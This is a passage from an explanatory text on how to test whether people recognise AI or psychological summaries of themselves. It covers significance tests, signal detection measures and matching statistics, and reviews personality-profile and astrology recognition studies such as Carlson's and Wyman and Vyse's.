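Participants' stated reasons are more useful for finding faults in the materials than for showing how people decided. Wu had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice on a new page. In 200 cases, that page showed only the response they had rejected. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some explained their preference with details found only in the rejected response. All the options should therefore stay on the screen, with the chosen one marked, while the participant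 writes. This prevents confusion about which text they chose, but they may still make up their explanation after choosing.

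## How can recognition be told apart from guessing?

People who are only guessing among four summaries should pick their own about a quarter of the time, but a group of them may do much better by luck. The researcher therefore needs to know how far luck could raise the number of correct choices.

### Counting correct choices

Suppose that 60 people each choose from four summaries and 24 of them pick their own, a recognition rate of 40%. If they were all guessing, the expected number would be 60 × ¼ = 15. The binomial test gives the probability that guessers would do at least as well as these people did. When each of *n* people has the same chance *c* of being right, the probability that exactly *k* of them are right is

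*P*(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) · *c*ᵏ · (1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. With *n* = 60 and *c* = ¼, adding up the probabilities for 24, 25 and so on up to 60 gives 0.0075. Guessers would get 24 or more right about once in 133 attempts.

That figure, the p-value, is one-sided because it counts only unusually high scores. The two-sided version also counts equally improbable low scores (here, six or fewer) and comes to 0.011. It is better for recognition tasks because something in the task can push people's scores below chance. For example, people may choose a distractor over their own summary because it is too generic for anyone to object to.

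The p-value does not show how well people recognise their summaries. A 95% confidence interval is more useful for that. Wilson's version of it contains every true rate *p* that satisfies

|0.40 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/60).

The square root is the typical distance between the observed and true rates in samples of 60. The interval runs from about 29% to 53%. These 60 people almost certainly did better than guessing, but the true rate could be barely above 25% or more than double that.

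The researcher can also work out in advance how many people to recruit. The usual aim is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the true rate is *p*₁ and not the chance rate *p*₀. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the approximate number is

*n* = [(1.96 · √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

With two options, *p*₀ is ½. If people recognise their own summary 75% of the time, about 29 participants are enough. If the true rate is 60%, the researcher needs about 194, and a study with 60 people would miss the effect more often than not. A finding of "no significant recognition" in a small study is therefore weak evidence that the summaries are generic.

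All of these calculations treat the choices as independent. If sixty people each complete five rounds, their 300 choices are not independent, because somebody who reads carefully in one round will probably do so in the others. The simplest solution is to calculate each person's success rate and treat that as one observation.

### When 1/*m* is the wrong baseline

Differences in how well summaries are written, or how easy they are to agree with, do not always affect the chance rate. Suppose four participants all see the same four summaries, one describing each of them. Nobody recognises their own, but each participant has a 70% chance of picking summary A because it reads well, and a 10% chance of picking each of the others. The person described in A will be right 70% of the time and the other three 10% of the time. The average is (70 + 10 + 10 + 10)/4 = 25%, the same as if the summaries were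 equally appealing.

The same cancelling happens whenever the researcher draws distractors at random from other participants' summaries. Each text in a set is then equally likely to be the participant's own, so participants who pick the most attractive text will be right no more often than chance.

Choosing near neighbours can upset this balance, because some summaries may then appear as distractors many times and others never. For example, a person with middling views may be the nearest neighbour of ten other participants. If middling summaries are also easy to accept, those ten people will be more likely to choose this person's summary over their own, while only one person can choose it correctly. The true baseline is then below 1/*m*, and a researcher who assumes 1/*m* will underestimate recognition. To avoid this, the researcher can sort participants into groups of four with similar views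 and show every member all four summaries. Each summary then appears once as the correct answer and three times as a distractor.

When the distractors are specially written, differences in how plausible the summaries sound don't cancel out across participants. Suppose the radiographer from the previous section sees her own summary, its opposite and a generic one. Hardly anyone in her profession wants companies to release powerful models without tests, so few would choose the opposite. A colleague who had never been interviewed might well choose the radiographer's summary almost half the time. Every participant's own summary has this same advantage, so recruiting more people won't remove it.

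### Using a control group

The remedy is to measure the advantage by giving the same sets of options to a control group, people who choose among texts that are all about someone else. The physicist Shawn Carlson used such a group in an astrology experiment described in the next section.

Suppose that 60% of owners choose their own summary from three options, and 45% of the control group, who have no connection to the text, choose that same summary. The owners' rate is 27 points above the chance rate of one third, but only the 15-point gap between the owners and the control group can be attributed to the summary being about the owner. The other 12 points come from the text's general appeal, which includes its style and any statements in it that are true of most people.

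A control group also makes the result less certain, because the baseline is then an estimate. If there are 60 people in each group, 36 owners and 27 controls choose the text. The owners' result has a p-value below 0.0001 when tested against one third, but about 0.10 when tested against the controls, which most researchers would not count as significant. The researcher would need about 173 people in each group to have 80% power to detect this difference.

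Members of the control group have to resemble the owners. If the owners are hospital staff and the controls are students, a difference between them may show only that hospital staff like texts about hospital staff. One way to get a good match is to have each participant do the task twice, first with their own set of options and later with a set made for somebody else.

The controls should also answer the same question as the owners. "Which describes you best?" works for both groups, since a person can answer it honestly even when the texts describe someone else. Asking the controls "Which was written about you?" would mean deceiving them, because it has no correct answer for them. For that question, the mock witnesses from the previous section are a better baseline, because they openly guess which summary is the real one.

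### Why a yes mixes two things

Adding a control group would help the simpler method of asking people whether a summary is accurate, and signal detection theory explains how. Psychologists first used this theory to study how well people hear faint tones, but it applies to any task in which someone has to tell two kinds of thing apart.

Suppose that reading a summary gives people a sense of how well it fits them. Their own summaries fit better on average than other people's, but both vary. Each reader has a threshold, called the criterion, and says yes to any summary that seems to fit better than that. The share of yeses therefore depends on how much better people's own summaries fit and on how high they set the criterion.

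*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example that applies easily to summaries. Suppose fit averages 0 for other people's summaries and 2 for people's own, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If readers say yes whenever fit exceeds a criterion of 0.5, they accept 93% of their own summaries and 31% of other people's. If they raise the criterion to 1.5, they accept 69% and 7%. A researcher who asks people only about their own summaries will see approval drop by 24 points and may conclude that the summaries have got worse, although they have not changed.

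The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ (d-prime). The researcher can calculate it from the share of yeses to people's own summaries, *H*, and the share of yeses to other people's, *F*:

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

The function *z* takes a proportion and gives how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for that proportion of the normal curve to lie below it, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. For the lenient readers, d′ is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2. For the strict ones, it is 0.5 − (−1.5), which is also 2.

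Companies that ask users whether a summary is accurate usually learn only *H*. Forer, whose students all received the same sketch, learnt something close to *F*. Calculating d′ requires both. The same confusion once affected medicine. In 1949, as Stanislaw and Todorov recount, the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes disagreed about the same X-ray. Researchers later found that this was partly because some were readier than others to report a problem.

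So a researcher who keeps the yes-or-no question should also show each participant somebody else's summary. If every participant approves their own summary, *z*(*H*) is infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of yeses and 1 to the number of answers, for both kinds of summary. The formula also assumes that fit varies equally within both kinds. Stanislaw and Todorov call this assumption particularly suspect, and researchers can't check it from yes-or-no answers alone. It could easily fail for AI summaries if the model describes some people very well and others very poorly.

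Participants in a forced-choice task don't need a criterion, because they only compare the options and choose the one that fits best. Strict and lenient participants with the same d′ will therefore have the same recognition rate, provided they don't favour any option in advance.

Researchers can use ratings to check one method against the other. If participants rate both their own and other people's summaries, researchers can plot *H* against *F* for every cut-off on the rating scale. The area under that curve is the expected share of correct choices if the same people had to pick their own summary from a pair. In the example with a d′ of 2, it is 92%.

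### Comparing tasks with different numbers of options

A recognition rate of 80% with two options and one of 61% with four look very different, but they reflect the same ability to tell summaries apart. To see why, take the case of two options first. A participant chooses correctly when their own summary seems to fit better than the distractor. The difference between the two fits has an average of d′. Its standard deviation is √2, because each text contributes a variance of 1. The recognition rate *p* therefore gives

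d′ = √2 · *z*(*p*).

For a rate of 80%, *z*(*p*) is 0.84 and d′ is about 1.19.

With *m* options, a person's own summary has to beat all *m* − 1 distractors, and the recognition rate is

*p* = ∫ φ(*x* − d′) · Φ(*x*)ᵐ⁻¹ d*x*.

Here *x* is how well the person's own summary seems to fit. The term φ(*x* − d′) is the height at *x* of a normal curve centred on d′, which measures how likely a fit of about *x* is. Φ(*x*) is the probability that a single distractor fits less well than that, and raising it to the power *m* − 1 gives the probability that all *m* − 1 distractors fit less well. The integral sign and d*x* mean adding up the product of these two terms over all possible values of *x*, from minus to plus infinity.

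No simple formula gives d′ from *p*, so researchers use tables or software. *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice* (Hacker and Ratcliff, 1979) contains the standard table, which replaced one from the 1960s that was sometimes wrong in the first decimal place. The figures below are derived from the 1979 table.

| Rate with two options | d′ | Rate with three | Rate with four | Rate with eight |
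|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 33% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 0.36 | 44% | 35% | 20% |
| 75% | 0.95 | 62% | 54% | 37% |
| 80% | 1.19 | 69% | 61% | 45% |
| 90% | 1.81 | 83% | 78% | 65% |

Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, repeated the calculation and got almost exactly the same values. They also found a shortcut that is accurate to within a quarter of a percentage point. The best-fitting of several distractors also follows a roughly normal curve, so the task amounts to comparing two things again. For four options, the shortcut is

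*p* ≈ Φ((d′ − 0.839)/1.255).

Putting in 1.19 gives Φ(0.28), or 61%, as in the table.

The 60 people described at the start of this section were right 40% of the time with four options, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.52. With two options, they would be expected to be right about 64% of the time. Converting the ends of the confidence interval to d′ gives a range of about 0.13 to 0.92, so the estimate is imprecise even though it is given to two decimal places.

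More options also make the test slightly more powerful, as *d' and variance of d' for four-alternative forced choice (4-AFC)* reports. A 60% true rate of correct choices with two options corresponds to 35% with four. By the sample-size formula, detecting the 60% rate takes about 194 people, and detecting the 35% rate takes about 155. But each person has to read four summaries instead of two, so the total amount of reading goes up.

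These conversions assume that all the distractors are equally far from the participant's own summary. If a researcher starts with a near neighbour's summary as the distractor and adds an opposite one and a random stranger's, the task becomes barely harder, and the formula for four options will overstate d′. d′ also doesn't correct for differences between studies in how similar the distractors are to the participant's summary. A d′ of 1.19 is easier to reach against random strangers' summaries than against near neighbours'. The assumption of equal spread is easier to drop, because *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (Das and Geisler, 2020) provides software that calculates error rates for any number of normal distributions, whatever their averages and spreads.

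The basic formulas also assume that nobody favours an option beforehand. *Auditory Sketches*, a study of how well people recognise heavily simplified sounds, had four possible answers and used a model that estimates a separate bias for each. This is possible when each answer is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In a recognition task with specially written distractors, the person's own summary is always right, so the model cannot separate its general appeal from recognition. The control group can. With two options, the corrected value is

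d′ = √2 · (*z*(*p*_owners) − *z*(*p*_controls)).

If 80% of owners and 60% of controls choose the text, d′ is 0.83 instead of 1.19. A d′ of 0.83 corresponds to a recognition rate of 72% when the two options are equally appealing.

### Matching everyone at once

In the designs described so far, each participant chooses from a separate set of options or one shared by a small group. A researcher can also have someone match *N* summaries to *N* people, assigning each summary to exactly one person. A group might do this together after a workshop. Evans, Carlyle and Paz (2023), in *Rigorous idiography*, recommend the method for personal material such as self-descriptions or drawings, which people produce in their own way and which are hard to score with questionnaires. In their version, a judge who knows the people but has never seen the material does the matching.

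The method dates back to at least the 1930s, although Evans and colleagues credit a paper published about twenty years before theirs with first describing it in psychology. In *The evaluation of the matching method* (1936), P. E. Vernon compared the available significance tests, partly by simulating the procedure. For studies with few judges and few correct matches, Vernon recommended a table of probabilities published in 1934.

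Guessing produces one correct match on average, whether the group has 5 people or 500. With *N* people and *N* texts, each person has a 1/*N* chance of getting the right text, so the expected number of correct matches is *N* × 1/*N* = 1.

The binomial test does not work here because the matches depend on one another. Anyone who has correctly placed three of four texts must also get the last one right. More generally, once one match is correct, the chance of guessing a second rises from 1/*N* to 1/(*N* − 1). For four texts, the binomial test gives the probability of a perfect score by guessing as (¼)⁴, or 1 in 256. The actual probability is 1 in 24, more than ten times higher, because there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the texts and only one is right.

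To find the correct probability of exactly *k* matches, one counts the ways to pick the *k* people who get the right text, then the ways to give everyone else a wrong one. Mathematicians call an arrangement in which everybody gets a wrong one a derangement. Random's *The Matching Problem*, an online mathematics text, derives the result:

*P*(*k*) = (1/*k*!) · [1 − 1/1! + 1/2! − 1/3! + … ± 1/(*N* − *k*)!].

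An exclamation mark after a number means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to that number, so 4! is 24. As *N* grows, the bracket quickly settles at about 0.368, so the probabilities soon hardly depend on *N*, as the table shows.

| Correct matches | *N* = 4 | *N* = 5 | *N* = 6 | *N* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.625 | 0.633 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| At least 2 | 0.292 | 0.258 | 0.265 | 0.264 |
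| At least 3 | 0.042 | 0.092 | 0.078 | 0.080 |
| At least 4 | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.019 |

Evans and colleagues draw a simple rule from this. Four or more correct matches are significant at the 5% level for any number of texts. (With four texts, three correct matches necessarily mean four, and with five texts, four mean five.)

A significant result shows that some of the texts contain information about some of the people, but it does not show how much. Four correct matches out of 10 and four out of 100 have the same p-value of about 0.019, although in the second case 96 people received the wrong summary. A researcher who wants to know how much information the texts contain should also report the share of correct matches.

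Some results are clear enough without a statistical test. In a 2005 study by Walters that Evans and colleagues describe, a therapist matched maps of the beliefs of 19 clients in drug treatment to the right people without a mistake. There are more than 10¹⁷ ways to assign 19 maps to 19 people, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But the therapist could have recognized clients from giveaways such as names or unusual words. Evans and colleagues advise removing these from the material, and Walters asked the therapist which clues had been most helpful.

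### Shuffling the answers

The formula for matches covers only one design. The probabilities change if judges may use the same text twice, or if several judges match the same texts. A permutation test can handle all these cases without a new formula. The researcher keeps the judges' answers fixed, randomly reassigns the texts to owners, and counts how many answers would now be correct, repeating this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of random assignments that give at least as many correct answers as the real one.

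Suppose five judges each match the same eight summaries to eight people. Their answers are not independent, since a misleading phrase in one summary may fool all five. Each shuffle therefore reassigns the summaries' owners once and rescores all five judges against that assignment. This preserves any tendency of the judges to agree in the shuffled results, so it cannot be mistaken for recognition.

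Brain researchers face the same problem when they test whether a person's brain scan is distinctive enough to identify them. They scan a group twice, then try to match each person's first scan to their second. In *Brain fingerprints along the language hierarchy*, researchers shuffled the identities 1,000 times to find the accuracy expected by chance. Wang, Sair and colleagues (2018), in *On statistical tests of functional connectome fingerprinting*, show that a Poisson distribution with an average of 1 approximates the number of chance matches in nearly all such studies. The probabilities in the table above approach the same distribution as *N* grows.

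Permutation tests are just as useful for the small groups recommended earlier. Suppose the 60 participants were split into 15 groups of four, and each group saw the summaries of its own four members. The researcher shuffles which summary belongs to whom within each group. If all four members chose the same text, exactly one of them is right in every shuffle, so that group adds no evidence. If the members of every group chose four different texts, the number of correct choices varies more by chance than the binomial test assumes. The one-sided p-value for 24 correct choices then rises from the binomial test's 0.0075 to about 0.02.

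## Can people recognise their own personality profiles?

Psychologists have tried recognition tasks on personality profiles since the 1950s. These profiles resemble an AI's summary of an interview, since people answer a long list of questions and someone else condenses the answers into a description. In several experiments, participants couldn't recognise their own profile, even though all the information in it came from them. One of those failures left half of a famous study without a usable result.

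### Real results against a generic text

The earliest experiments put a person's real test result next to a fake one. In 1955, Norman Sundberg did this with the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire that psychologists use mainly with patients. Dickson and Kelly report that the women tended to prefer the fake interpretation but the men did not. If the women had recognised their own results, they should have tended to prefer the real ones.

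Merrens and Richards got a clearer result in 1970. Their 120 participants significantly preferred a generalised text to interpretations based on their own test scores, and rated it more highly. Dickson and Kelly cite the experiment as a warning that psychologists may learn to write vaguely if clients praise vague reports more than specific ones. An AI company that rewards its model for high accuracy ratings could train it to write vaguely too.

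A generic text has an advantage because it contains almost nothing that could be wrong, so neither experiment shows that the real interpretations were worthless. To test whether the real profiles contained anything specific to each person, the researchers would have needed to use other people's real profiles as distractors.

Training may also affect which text people value. In a 1976 study by Schroeder and Lesyk, first-year psychology students found a real MMPI sketch no more informative or useful than a Barnum sketch. Clinical psychology students rated the real one significantly higher on both counts, presumably because they knew that describing someone as sometimes self-critical conveys little information.

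Harris and Greene (1984), in *Students' Perception of Actual, Trivial, and Inaccurate Personality Feedback*, gave students their real feedback, a Barnum text and the exact opposite of their scores on the California Psychological Inventory (CPI). The CPI has 480 true-or-false items and produces scores on 18 scales, such as dominance, sociability and self-control. The students thought the Barnum text more accurate but less individual than their real feedback. They could reliably tell the three texts apart when they rated accuracy, uniqueness, usefulness and how much they had learnt about themselves.

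The students rated the Barnum text as less individual than even a text that said the opposite of their real feedback. Apparently a text can seem individual just by being specific, even if it is false. Asking people how individual a summary is may therefore identify a bland one, but it won't reliably identify one that is detailed and wrong.

### Telling a profile from its opposite

Five years earlier, Greene, Harris and Macon had shown each student their real CPI profile and an inverted one, and asked which was theirs. Senior and graduate students could reliably tell, but sophomores (second-year students) could not.

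The first experiment included only 17 sophomores, so it is weak evidence that people learn to recognise themselves between the ages of 19 and 21. With two options and 17 people, a two-sided binomial test is significant only if at least 13 choose correctly. If the true recognition rate were 70%, that would happen only about 39% of the time. In a second experiment, sophomores did pick their real profiles significantly more often than chance, and the share who succeeded did not differ significantly from the share in the first. Greene and colleagues concluded that the effect in sophomores was small and that the first experiment had lacked the power to detect it.

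The second experiment also used the Differential Aptitude Test, which ranks people on abilities such as verbal and numerical reasoning. The sophomores were significantly better at recognising these results than their CPI profiles. One likely reason is that students get marks for verbal and numerical work throughout school and can see how their classmates do, but they don't get marks for personality traits such as self-control.

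Opposites are easy distractors, as the radiographer's example showed, so these results come from an easy test. They do show that CPI scores contain something people can recognise. The results are very different when people see only the opposite. Dean and Kelly (2003), in *Is Astrology Relevant to Consciousness and Psi?*, recount that the psychologist Ray Hyman read palms for money as a teenager and believed in it because clients praised the readings. When he told clients the opposite of what their palms indicated, they praised those readings just as highly. Dean found the same in 1987 with reversed readings of birth charts.

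The comparison is inexact because Hyman's clients had paid for a conversation with a reader who could respond to their reactions, and because a reversed palm reading is not necessarily false if the original had no basis. Still, the clients probably could not have discovered the reversal without a second reading to compare with the first.

### Carlson's astrology experiment

The best-known recognition task with personality descriptions was a test of astrology. Carlson (1983, *Double-Blind Test of Astrology*) examined whether the positions of the planets at birth reveal a person's general character. *Nature* published the work in 1985 as *A double-blind test of astrology*. Carlson asked the National Council for Geocosmic Research, an astrologers' organisation, for advisers, who helped design the experiment and listed about 90 respected astrologers with some background in psychology. Twenty-eight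 agreed to take part.

Carlson recruited volunteers through newspapers, classes and notices around the University of California, Berkeley. About 70% were students. Everyone took the California Psychological Inventory (CPI) and had to document their time of birth, since the astrologers wanted it accurate to within 15 minutes. Carlson turned away people who strongly disbelieved in astrology, because they might avoid the best-fitting description on purpose.

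He also excluded anyone who had already had a birth chart made, because they would know what to look for. This was also sensible because someone who has had a chart for years may have come to see themselves as it describes them. In a 1974 study that Dickson and Kelly describe, people who had read a horoscope calling them dominant later rated themselves as more dominant than people whose horoscope had said the opposite.

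Two of the advisers produced the charts by computer, and the astrologers wrote an interpretation of each. *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests* (Ertel, 2009) gives the limit as 1,000 words. Every interpretation had the same five headings: personality, relationships, education, career and current situation. The astrologers could not use astrological terms or mention the chart or the person's age, because a volunteer who knew they had "Aries ascending" could have used the phrase to find their own text. Carlson also banned advice and predictions, because people might reject an accurate description if they disliked the advice in it.

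Eight to ten weeks after handing in their birth data, the volunteers received three interpretations: their own and those of two other people chosen at random. They picked the best and second-best fit, and rated all three from 1 to 10. Guessing would give a correct first choice one third of the time, and the astrologers predicted that people would choose correctly at least half the time.

Carlson used these two figures to decide how many people to recruit. He wanted the number of correct choices predicted by the astrologers, *n*/2, to be four standard deviations above the number expected from guessing, *n*/3:

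*n*/2 = *n*/3 + 4 · √(*n* · ⅓ · ⅔).

The solution is *n* = 128, so he recruited 128 people for the test group and another 128 as controls. Many of the 256 moved away, lost interest or failed to follow the instructions, and two withdrew for religious reasons. That left 83 people in the test group and 94 controls, which reduced the distance between the two predictions to 3.2 standard deviations.

The control group accounted for what people already knew about astrology. Many people know from newspapers which traits their sun sign (Aries, Taurus and so on) is supposed to give them. If the astrologers relied on the sun sign, a Leo could pick the text about a proud, generous person even if astrology were false. Carlson therefore matched each member of the test group with a control who had the same sun sign but was at least three years older or younger, so that the rest of their charts would differ.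 The control read the same three texts, none of which was written for them, so knowledge of sun signs would help both groups equally.

Carlson did not assign people to groups entirely at random. He put all 43 people who could not document their time of birth in the control group. There is no obvious reason this would affect which horoscopes they preferred, but random assignment would have removed the doubt.

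### What the volunteers chose

Carlson also gave people three CPI profiles, their own and two random ones, to see whether they could recognise their own profile from a standard psychological test. Fewer people completed this part. The table shows how each group ranked the profile or interpretation that belonged to the member of the test group.

| Material and group | People | Ranked it first | Ranked it second | Ranked it third |
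|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrology, test group | 83 | 28 (34%) | 33 (40%) | 22 (27%) |
| Astrology, control group | 94 | 42 (45%) | 34 (36%) | 18 (19%) |
| CPI, test group | 56 | 25 (45%) | 16 (29%) | 15 (27%) |
| CPI, control group | 50 | 21 (42%) | 13 (26%) | 16 (32%) |

People chose their own astrological interpretation 34% of the time, almost exactly the chance rate. The 95% confidence interval, 24% to 44%, excludes the 50% that the astrologers had predicted.

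Oddly, the controls chose the same texts 45% of the time, although the texts were about somebody else. This is 2.34 standard deviations above chance, just below the threshold of 2.5 that Carlson had set in advance. Knowledge of sun signs can't explain it, because the test group had the same knowledge and did no better than chance. Carlson attributed the result to luck, which is probably right, since the table contains a dozen figures and one of them was fairly likely to look unusual.

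Carlson also wanted to learn which parts of the interpretations people recognised, so he asked them to rate and rank each of the five sections separately. When he opened the first envelopes, he saw that people who preferred one text overall had ranked nearly all of its sections first. They might have judged the section on education by what they had already read under personality, so Carlson discarded these data. Ratings of single sentences within one text may likewise largely repeat the reader's overall impression, which would make it hard to tell which claims in a summary are right.

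### Why Carlson drew no conclusion

Carlson did not treat the recognition rate of 34%, against a predicted 50%, as a refutation of astrology, because the same people had also failed to recognise their CPI profiles. They chose their own profile 45% of the time, but the controls chose it 42% of the time. If people can't recognise even an accurate description of themselves, they will fail this test however well astrology works.

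Each CPI profile was a graph, with a line connecting the person's scores on the 18 scales and the average marked for comparison. Some scales had everyday names such as "tolerance" and "responsibility", but others had less familiar names such as "communality", "capacity for status" and "achievement via conformance". Volunteers also received three sample profiles, a summary of what high and low scores tend to mean for men and women, and a letter explaining how to choose.

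Carlson suggested four reasons for the failure. People may have had trouble reading the graphs. They may have recognised an unflattering profile as their own and chosen another to avoid admitting it. The CPI may measure traits that people don't easily see in themselves. Or people may be unable to recognise accurate descriptions of themselves. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

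Carlson consulted Harrison Gough, the Berkeley psychologist who created the CPI. Gough searched the literature for experiments showing that people could recognise accurate descriptions of themselves, and Carlson reported in the preprint that, as far as they knew, nobody had done such a test. They had missed a study by Greene, Harris and Macon, published four years earlier, in which students picked out their real profiles on Gough's own questionnaire. That study used an easier distractor than Carlson's, but its result counts against the idea that people can't recognise their CPI results at all.

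Carlson's figures don't strongly support that idea either. With 25 correct choices out of 56, the confidence interval for the recognition rate runs from 32% to 58%. The true rate could be no better than guessing, or above the 50% the astrologers promised for their own texts. Compared with the controls, the test group might be anywhere from 16 percentage points worse to 22 points better. The CPI part was too small to show whether people could recognise their profiles, which is what Carlson needed it to show.

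It was also not quite the right check, because people who can't find themselves in a graph with 18 points might still find themselves in 1,000 words of prose. Carlson recognised this, and wrote that before anyone could trust a positive result for astrology, researchers would have to show that people recognise the kind of information astrologers provide when it comes from a reliable source. A test of AI summaries would likewise need to include some summaries that are known to be good, in the same style and at the same length, because if participants can't find those either, the task is at fault.

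### The dispute over the astrologers' choices

Carlson's experiment is famous for its test of astrologers, which did not involve self-recognition. The astrologers received a birth chart and three CPI profiles, and had to choose the profile that belonged to the chart's owner. They were right 40 times out of 116 (34%), which was 3.3 standard deviations below the 50% they had predicted. Carlson concluded that the experiment clearly refuted astrology.

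Ertel, a psychologist at the University of Göttingen, disagreed. Carlson had analysed the first, second and third choices separately, although he had planned before seeing the data to test whether the right profile came first *or* second more often than expected. By Ertel's count it did so 86 times, against 77.3 expected by chance (p = .054). Ertel also found that profiles the astrologers had rated higher were slightly more likely to be the right ones (p = .037). He thought these results made Carlson's verdict untenable, though he did not regard them as proof of astrology.

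The point about the planned analysis is fair, but the evidence is weak. Both p-values are one-sided, and two-sided versions would be about twice as large. Ertel calls the ratings a replication of the choices because the method differs, but the same astrologers judged the same profiles against the same charts, so a lucky guess would tend to affect both results. He also treated the 306 ratings as independent observations, although they came in sets of up to three per chart. A permutation test that shuffled the right answer within each set would have been safer.

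Supporters of astrology have cited the reanalysis. Ken McRitchie, in *Support for astrology from Carlson experiment*, repeats both p-values and calls them evidence consistent with astrology. Other experiments have found evidence against it. McGrew and McFall (1990), in *A Scientific Inquiry into the Validity of Astrology*, gave six expert astrologers much richer material than CPI profiles, including life histories, photographs and the results of two psychological tests. The astrologers tried to match 23 birth charts to the right people, but did no better than chance or a non-astrologer. Dean and Kelly's meta-analysis of more than forty controlled studies also found no significant ability among astrologers.

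Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and behaviour, later tested whether astrologers could match charts to people, and they again did no better than guessing. Those who claimed the most expertise agreed with one another on 28% of their choices, compared with 20% expected from random picks. Given these results, the small effect in Ertel's reanalysis was most likely luck.

Ertel also reanalysed the two self-recognition parts and found no significant effect in either. The volunteers ranked their own astrological interpretation first or second 73% of the time, compared with 81% for the controls (p = .24). For the CPI profiles, the figures were 73% and 68% (p = .28, one-sided). He mentions a suspicion that Carlson accidentally swapped the two groups' astrology data, but calls it unverifiable speculation. Even if the data had been swapped, the prediction would have failed, because the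 test group's rate would be 45%, below 50%, and the difference in first choices between the groups would still not be significant (p ≈ .14).

Some of Ertel's objections apply to recognition tasks in general. He argues that Carlson should have used two options instead of three, because comparing a pair is simpler. Extra options make a recognition task slightly more powerful statistically, but they also give volunteers more to read. Three interpretations could come to 3,000 words, and Ertel suspects that the volunteers made too little effort.

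He also points out that random distractors will sometimes closely resemble the right answer. Teresa Hamilton, an astrologer who withdrew from the experiment, complained that the three CPI profiles were often quite similar. Such similarity would lower the recognition rate, but it isn't unfair if the purpose is to find out how well profiles distinguish people, because a questionnaire that gives two strangers nearly the same profile hasn't distinguished them.

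### A test that students could pass

Carlson's experiment lacked a description that people could be shown to recognise. A later study, Wyman and Vyse's *Science versus the stars* (2008), included one. Vyse, a psychologist at Connecticut College, recalls that the study began with a student, an astrology enthusiast, who wanted to test astrology for an honours thesis and was willing to accept any result. The 52 participants, students with an average age of 19, gave their date, time and place of birth and filled in the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, a questionnaire that measures neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

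Three weeks later, according to Discover's *Are personality tests any more accurate than astrology?*, each student received two personality summaries and two astrological ones. One personality summary was based on the student's own answers and the other on those of a random other participant. The astrological summaries, produced by commercial software, were also the student's own and someone else's. The students had to pick their own summary from each pair, and neither they nor the person handing out the summaries knew which was correct.

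About 80% of the students picked their own personality summary, but they did no better than guessing with the astrological summaries. If 42 of the 52 were right about the personality summary, the confidence interval runs from 68% to 89%. So these students could recognise a description of themselves under these conditions, which makes their failure to recognise their astrological summaries much more informative than the failure of Carlson's volunteers.

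Wyman and Vyse found a Barnum effect in the accuracy ratings for both kinds of summary. A researcher with only those ratings could have concluded instead that both methods describe people well. Statements that are true of students in general raise the ratings without helping a student choose between two summaries.

Those ratings may be somewhat higher than other groups would give. Hunt and Biggs studied employees and concluded that this group may be less gullible about false personality descriptions than earlier research, much of it on students, suggests.

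Discover was not very impressed by the 80%, and with reason. Suppose that a share *x* of the students truly recognised their summary and the others guessed. Half of the guessers would be right, so

*x* + (1 − *x*)/2 = 0.8,

which gives *x* = 0.6. On this simple model, two in five students could not tell a summary of their own answers from a summary of somebody else's, three weeks after giving those answers. Discover suggests that the questionnaire may be poor, that the students may have forgotten their answers, or that students at one college may be much alike.

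The students also had to say which of all four summaries fitted them best. Fifty-five per cent chose the personality summary built from their own answers, 10% chose the other student's, and 35% chose one of the astrological texts, which had no demonstrated connection to them. Wyman and Vyse called the results "less of an endorsement of psychological measures than a further indictment of astrology".

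Robert Currey, who defends astrology, raises several objections to the experiment. He finds it interesting that 55% of the students who preferred an astrological text overall chose the real one, though he admits that this isn't significant. There were about 18 such students, so about ten chose the real text and eight didn't. He also argues that 19-year-olds don't know themselves well enough for such a test, but the students did recognise their personality summaries, as did the sophomores in Greene's second experiment.

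His strongest objection is that the texts differed in length and complexity. The astrological summary contained 29 separate statements, while the NEO covered only five dimensions, and Wyman and Vyse conceded that this may have made the astrological summary harder to judge. Some of the gap between 80% and chance could therefore come from this difference. To test this, a researcher could write up the five NEO scores as 29 statements in the style of a horoscope and see whether students still recognised them.

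### Why one inventory and not the other?

People recognised their NEO summaries but not their CPI profiles, even though both came from their own answers. Carlson's CPI task had three options and Wyman and Vyse's NEO task had two, so the raw rates of 45% and 80% can't be compared directly. By the conversion in the previous section, 45% with three options corresponds to about 61% with two (confidence interval roughly 49% to 72%), which is still well below 80%. The confidence intervals for the two studies overlap a little, but chance alone would produce a gap this large only a few times in a hundred.

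The type of distractor can't explain the difference, because both experiments drew the wrong options at random from the other participants. If anything, students at one small college should be harder to tell apart than people recruited through newspapers around San Francisco Bay. But the two experiments differed in several other ways, and nobody has varied these one at a time, so any explanation is conjecture.

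The most obvious explanation is the format. A student who reads that she enjoys parties and worries a lot can compare this with her own life. A volunteer looking at a graph has to look up what a high score on "social presence" means, decide whether it applies, and repeat this for 18 scales for each of three people. Each score also shows how far the person is above or below average, so the volunteer needs to know how sociable other people are as well as how sociable he is. Forer doubted that people know this, and comparing the words "outgoing" and "reserved" requires less knowledge of other people.

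Still, people can make some use of graphs. In a thesis on personality tests in hiring, Morgan (1992) argues that people can predict their own test results. In one of Morgan's experiments, people took the CPI and also rated themselves on its profile form. Someone who can draw roughly the right line should have a fair chance of recognising it. But those people had only their own profile to think about, while Carlson's volunteers had to compare three.

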